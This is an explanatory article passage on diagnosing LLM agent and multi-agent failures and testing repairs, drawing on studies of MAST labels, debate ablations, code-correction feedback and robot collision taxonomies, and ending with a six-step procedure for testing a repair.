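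The 53% comes from a tutorial by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) on debugging a simple agent system with automatic MAST labels. It is their best result, not an average, and they don't make clear whether it is a relative improvement. If it is, the two gains could be about the same size, because a rise in the success rate from 30% to 46% is a relative improvement of 53% and a gain of 16 percentage points.

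Sebin and colleagues also used MAST to label 310 traces of agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. They recommended a repair for each model but did not test these repairs. Their results show why the most common error isn't always the one to repair. Step repetition is the most common failure mode in the original MAST data, at 15.7% according to Meiklejohn, but it also occurred in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. An agent may need to check a measurement several times to see whether a fault has cleared, so a rule against repeating steps could make the agent perform worse.

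Pitre and colleagues ran a better controlled test of changes to multi-agent debates. They compared, on the same questions, setups that differed in only one respect.

| Change | Effect on the failure rate | Effect on the kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agents retrieve evidence | Fell from 74.6% to 36.4% | Premature consensus and wrong framing became less frequent |
| Use seven agents instead of three | No significant change | Fewer reasoning errors, but more failures after an agent had abstained and more suppression of correct minority answers |
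| Add a supervisor | No significant change | Less switching back and forth between answers |
| Give the agents explicit roles | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The 95% interval for the gain from retrieval was 33 to 44 percentage points on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Better evidence made the agents fail much less often, while changing the team mostly affected which kinds of errors they made. The lack of an effect from roles doesn't contradict the ChatDev result, because debaters all answer the same question, whereas ChatDev's agents divide up a project and can leave work undone if their roles are unclear.

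Retrieval reduced the number of consensus errors, but they made up a larger share of failures in debates with tools than in debates without tools because total failures fell by a greater proportion. Error shares alone would therefore have been misleading about the effect of retrieval.

Even after comparing failed debates with successful ones, an analyst might not have tried retrieval and would more naturally have worked on framing. Errors in using tools or evidence were about as common in successful debates (39%) as in failed ones (38%), while persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep misunderstanding the question in the same way, occurred in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. But agents can't misuse a relevant document they never receive, and its absence may lead them to settle on a wrong framing, which is the error a coder would see. The gap in framing may also be somewhat too large,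 because the prompt used to label the failures assumed that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for the successes did not reveal the outcome.

Pitre and colleagues recommend checking the evidence before agents agree, and they trained a model to predict premature consensus one round in advance. The model was right about 66% of debates, compared with 56% for a rule that never gives a warning. They did not test whether acting on the warnings would produce more correct answers.

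### Some errors are easier to fix

A model may be unable to fix an error even when the symptom is clear. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 up to ten attempts at each of 32 programming problems that models had often failed, with feedback after each failed attempt.

| Error | Feedback | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
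|---|---|---|---|
| The code does not compile | The error message | No cases | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| The program crashes | The error message | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| The output is wrong | A failed test, with the expected and actual outputs | 192 of 572 (34%) | 215 of 612 (35%) |
| The program is too slow | A request to make the algorithm faster | 22 of 118 (19%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |
| The program uses too much memory | A request to use less memory | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

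Zhang and Kothari conclude that compile errors and crashes are the easiest to fix. For crashes, this is true only in Python. Ten of the 17 crashes in Java came from GPT-4.1-mini, which fixed none of them.

An error counted as fixed if the next attempt passed more test cases, even if the program still failed. DeepSeek-R1 tried a problem called "Longest Special Path II" ten times and exceeded the time limit every time. Its fourth attempt passed 99.56% of the tests and its fifth passed 99.85%, so by this definition it had fixed an error. Problems like this one also strongly affect the percentages because each attempt counts separately.

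The low rate for slow programs may partly reflect the feedback, which gives the model a specific case to work on when its output is wrong but only an instruction to be faster when its program is too slow. The timing of that instruction may also matter. In a separate experiment on 200 problems, the researchers added the sentence "Optimize the time complexity of your algorithm" to the original prompt, and all four models produced fewer Java programs that were too slow. The feedback for slow programs contained the same sentence, but it came after the model had already chosen an algorithm.

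The experiment had no comparison group that retried without feedback, so it doesn't show how much the feedback helped. The researchers chose the 32 problems because models had failed them, and some of those failures were probably bad luck that wouldn't have recurred on another attempt. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 32 in the original single-attempt test, but in one trial run with feedback it solved 68.8% of problems within ten attempts.

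### Collecting data where a robot fails

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, included a comparison group. They studied a simulated robot that navigates an office using a camera. One AI model explained each collision, and another grouped the explanations into types. The resulting taxonomy included collisions with thin protruding objects, collisions with blank walls, and misjudged gaps.

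The researchers then collected 40,000 more training samples in places where these types of collision were likely. For comparison, they trained another version of the robot's controller on the same number of samples from all over the environment.

| Training | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Original | 46% |
| With 40,000 more samples from all over | 34% |
| With 40,000 more samples from high-risk places | 18% |

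Extra data alone lowered the failure rate by 12 points, and using the taxonomy to choose where to add it lowered the rate by another 16. Without the comparison group, the full 28-point drop would have seemed to come from the taxonomy.

Even the 16 points may not all depend on the taxonomy. The researchers could have collected samples near every previous collision without sorting the collisions into types, and that might have worked as well. They also report only the overall failure rate after retraining, so we can't tell whether collisions with blank walls became rarer or whether the robot improved everywhere.

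Another of their experiments tests the taxonomy more directly. A vision-language model monitored camera images from a robot or car and warned of likely collisions, with or without the list of failure types in its prompt. With the list, its F1 score rose from 54.1 to 71.4 on dashcam videos, from 67.4 to 77.2 on the indoor robot, and from 40.5 to 50.0 when the robot was in a different building. The researchers showed one case in which a warning made the robot switch to a backup controller and avoid a glass door, but one case can't show how often such warnings prevent collisions.

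### A procedure for testing a repair

The following steps use the safeguards in these studies and add some that they lacked.

1. Rank the error types by frequency, cost and how likely a repair is to work. Take the invented agent from the earlier results table, which failed 200 of 1,000 tasks. Suppose that an ordinary failure costs 1 unit and a severe one costs 25, and that small trials suggest the repair rates below.

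   | Error type | Failures | Severe failures | Total cost | Expected repair rate | Expected saving |
   |---|---|---|---|---|---|
   | Wrong output format | 80 | 0 | 80 | 90% | 72 |
   | Calculation error | 60 | 6 | 204 | 40% | 82 |
   | Overwrites the wrong file | 12 | 12 | 300 | 80% | 240 |

Format errors are the most common, but fixing the file errors would save over three times as much. These savings are upper limits, since some failures contain other errors. The developer should also consider how much effort each fix takes. If correcting the format takes ten minutes, it makes sense to do that first.

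2. Write down the suspected cause and what should happen if it is right. For the file errors, the hypothesis might be that the agent confuses files with similar names. Showing it the full path of each file should then prevent most of the errors involving similar names and few of the others. Making this prediction beforehand stops the developer from treating any improvement as confirmation.

3. Change one thing and keep the old version for comparison. If the repair adds training data, computing time or extra attempts, give another version the same amount without aiming it at the error. When a developer changes the prompt, the tools and the model together, a better score won't show which change to keep.

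4. Run every version on fresh tasks, several times each. A repair designed around particular failures may work only on those. Previously failed tasks also tend to look better on a rerun, since a task that the agent fails half the time will seem repaired half the time even if nobody has changed anything. The fresh tasks should include kinds that the agent already handled well, in case the repair breaks something. They also need enough opportunities for the error. If the agent overwrites no wrong files in 20 new opportunities, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

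5. Recode the failures. Mix the outputs of all the versions together, so that the coders don't know which ones came from the repaired agent, and let them add codes for new kinds of error. Then compare the number of errors of each type, or their error rates, instead of their shares. Suppose the developer gives the agent a calculator and tests it on 1,000 fresh tasks, with one primary label per failure:

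   | Primary label | Old version | If the errors disappear | If most of them move |
   |---|---|---|---|
   | Calculation error | 60 | 20 | 20 |
   | Misread the question | 50 | 50 | 85 |
   | Other errors | 90 | 90 | 90 |
   | **All failures** | **200** | **160** | **195** |
   | Calculation errors as a share of failures | 30% | 12.5% | 10.3% |

Calculation errors fall from 60 to 20 in both cases, but the agent improves much more in the first. In the second, the repair barely helps, yet calculation errors fall further as a share of failures.

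6. If the errors have moved, read the tasks whose label changed. The agent may have been misreading those questions all along, with the calculation error merely the easiest mistake to see. Or the failures may have contained two errors, and the old coding recorded only one. In either case, the developer can keep the calculator and work on the misreadings next. A repair that moves errors can still be worth keeping if the new ones do less harm. For example, an agent that stops and asks before replacing a file may fail just as many tasks as before, but the user still has the file.
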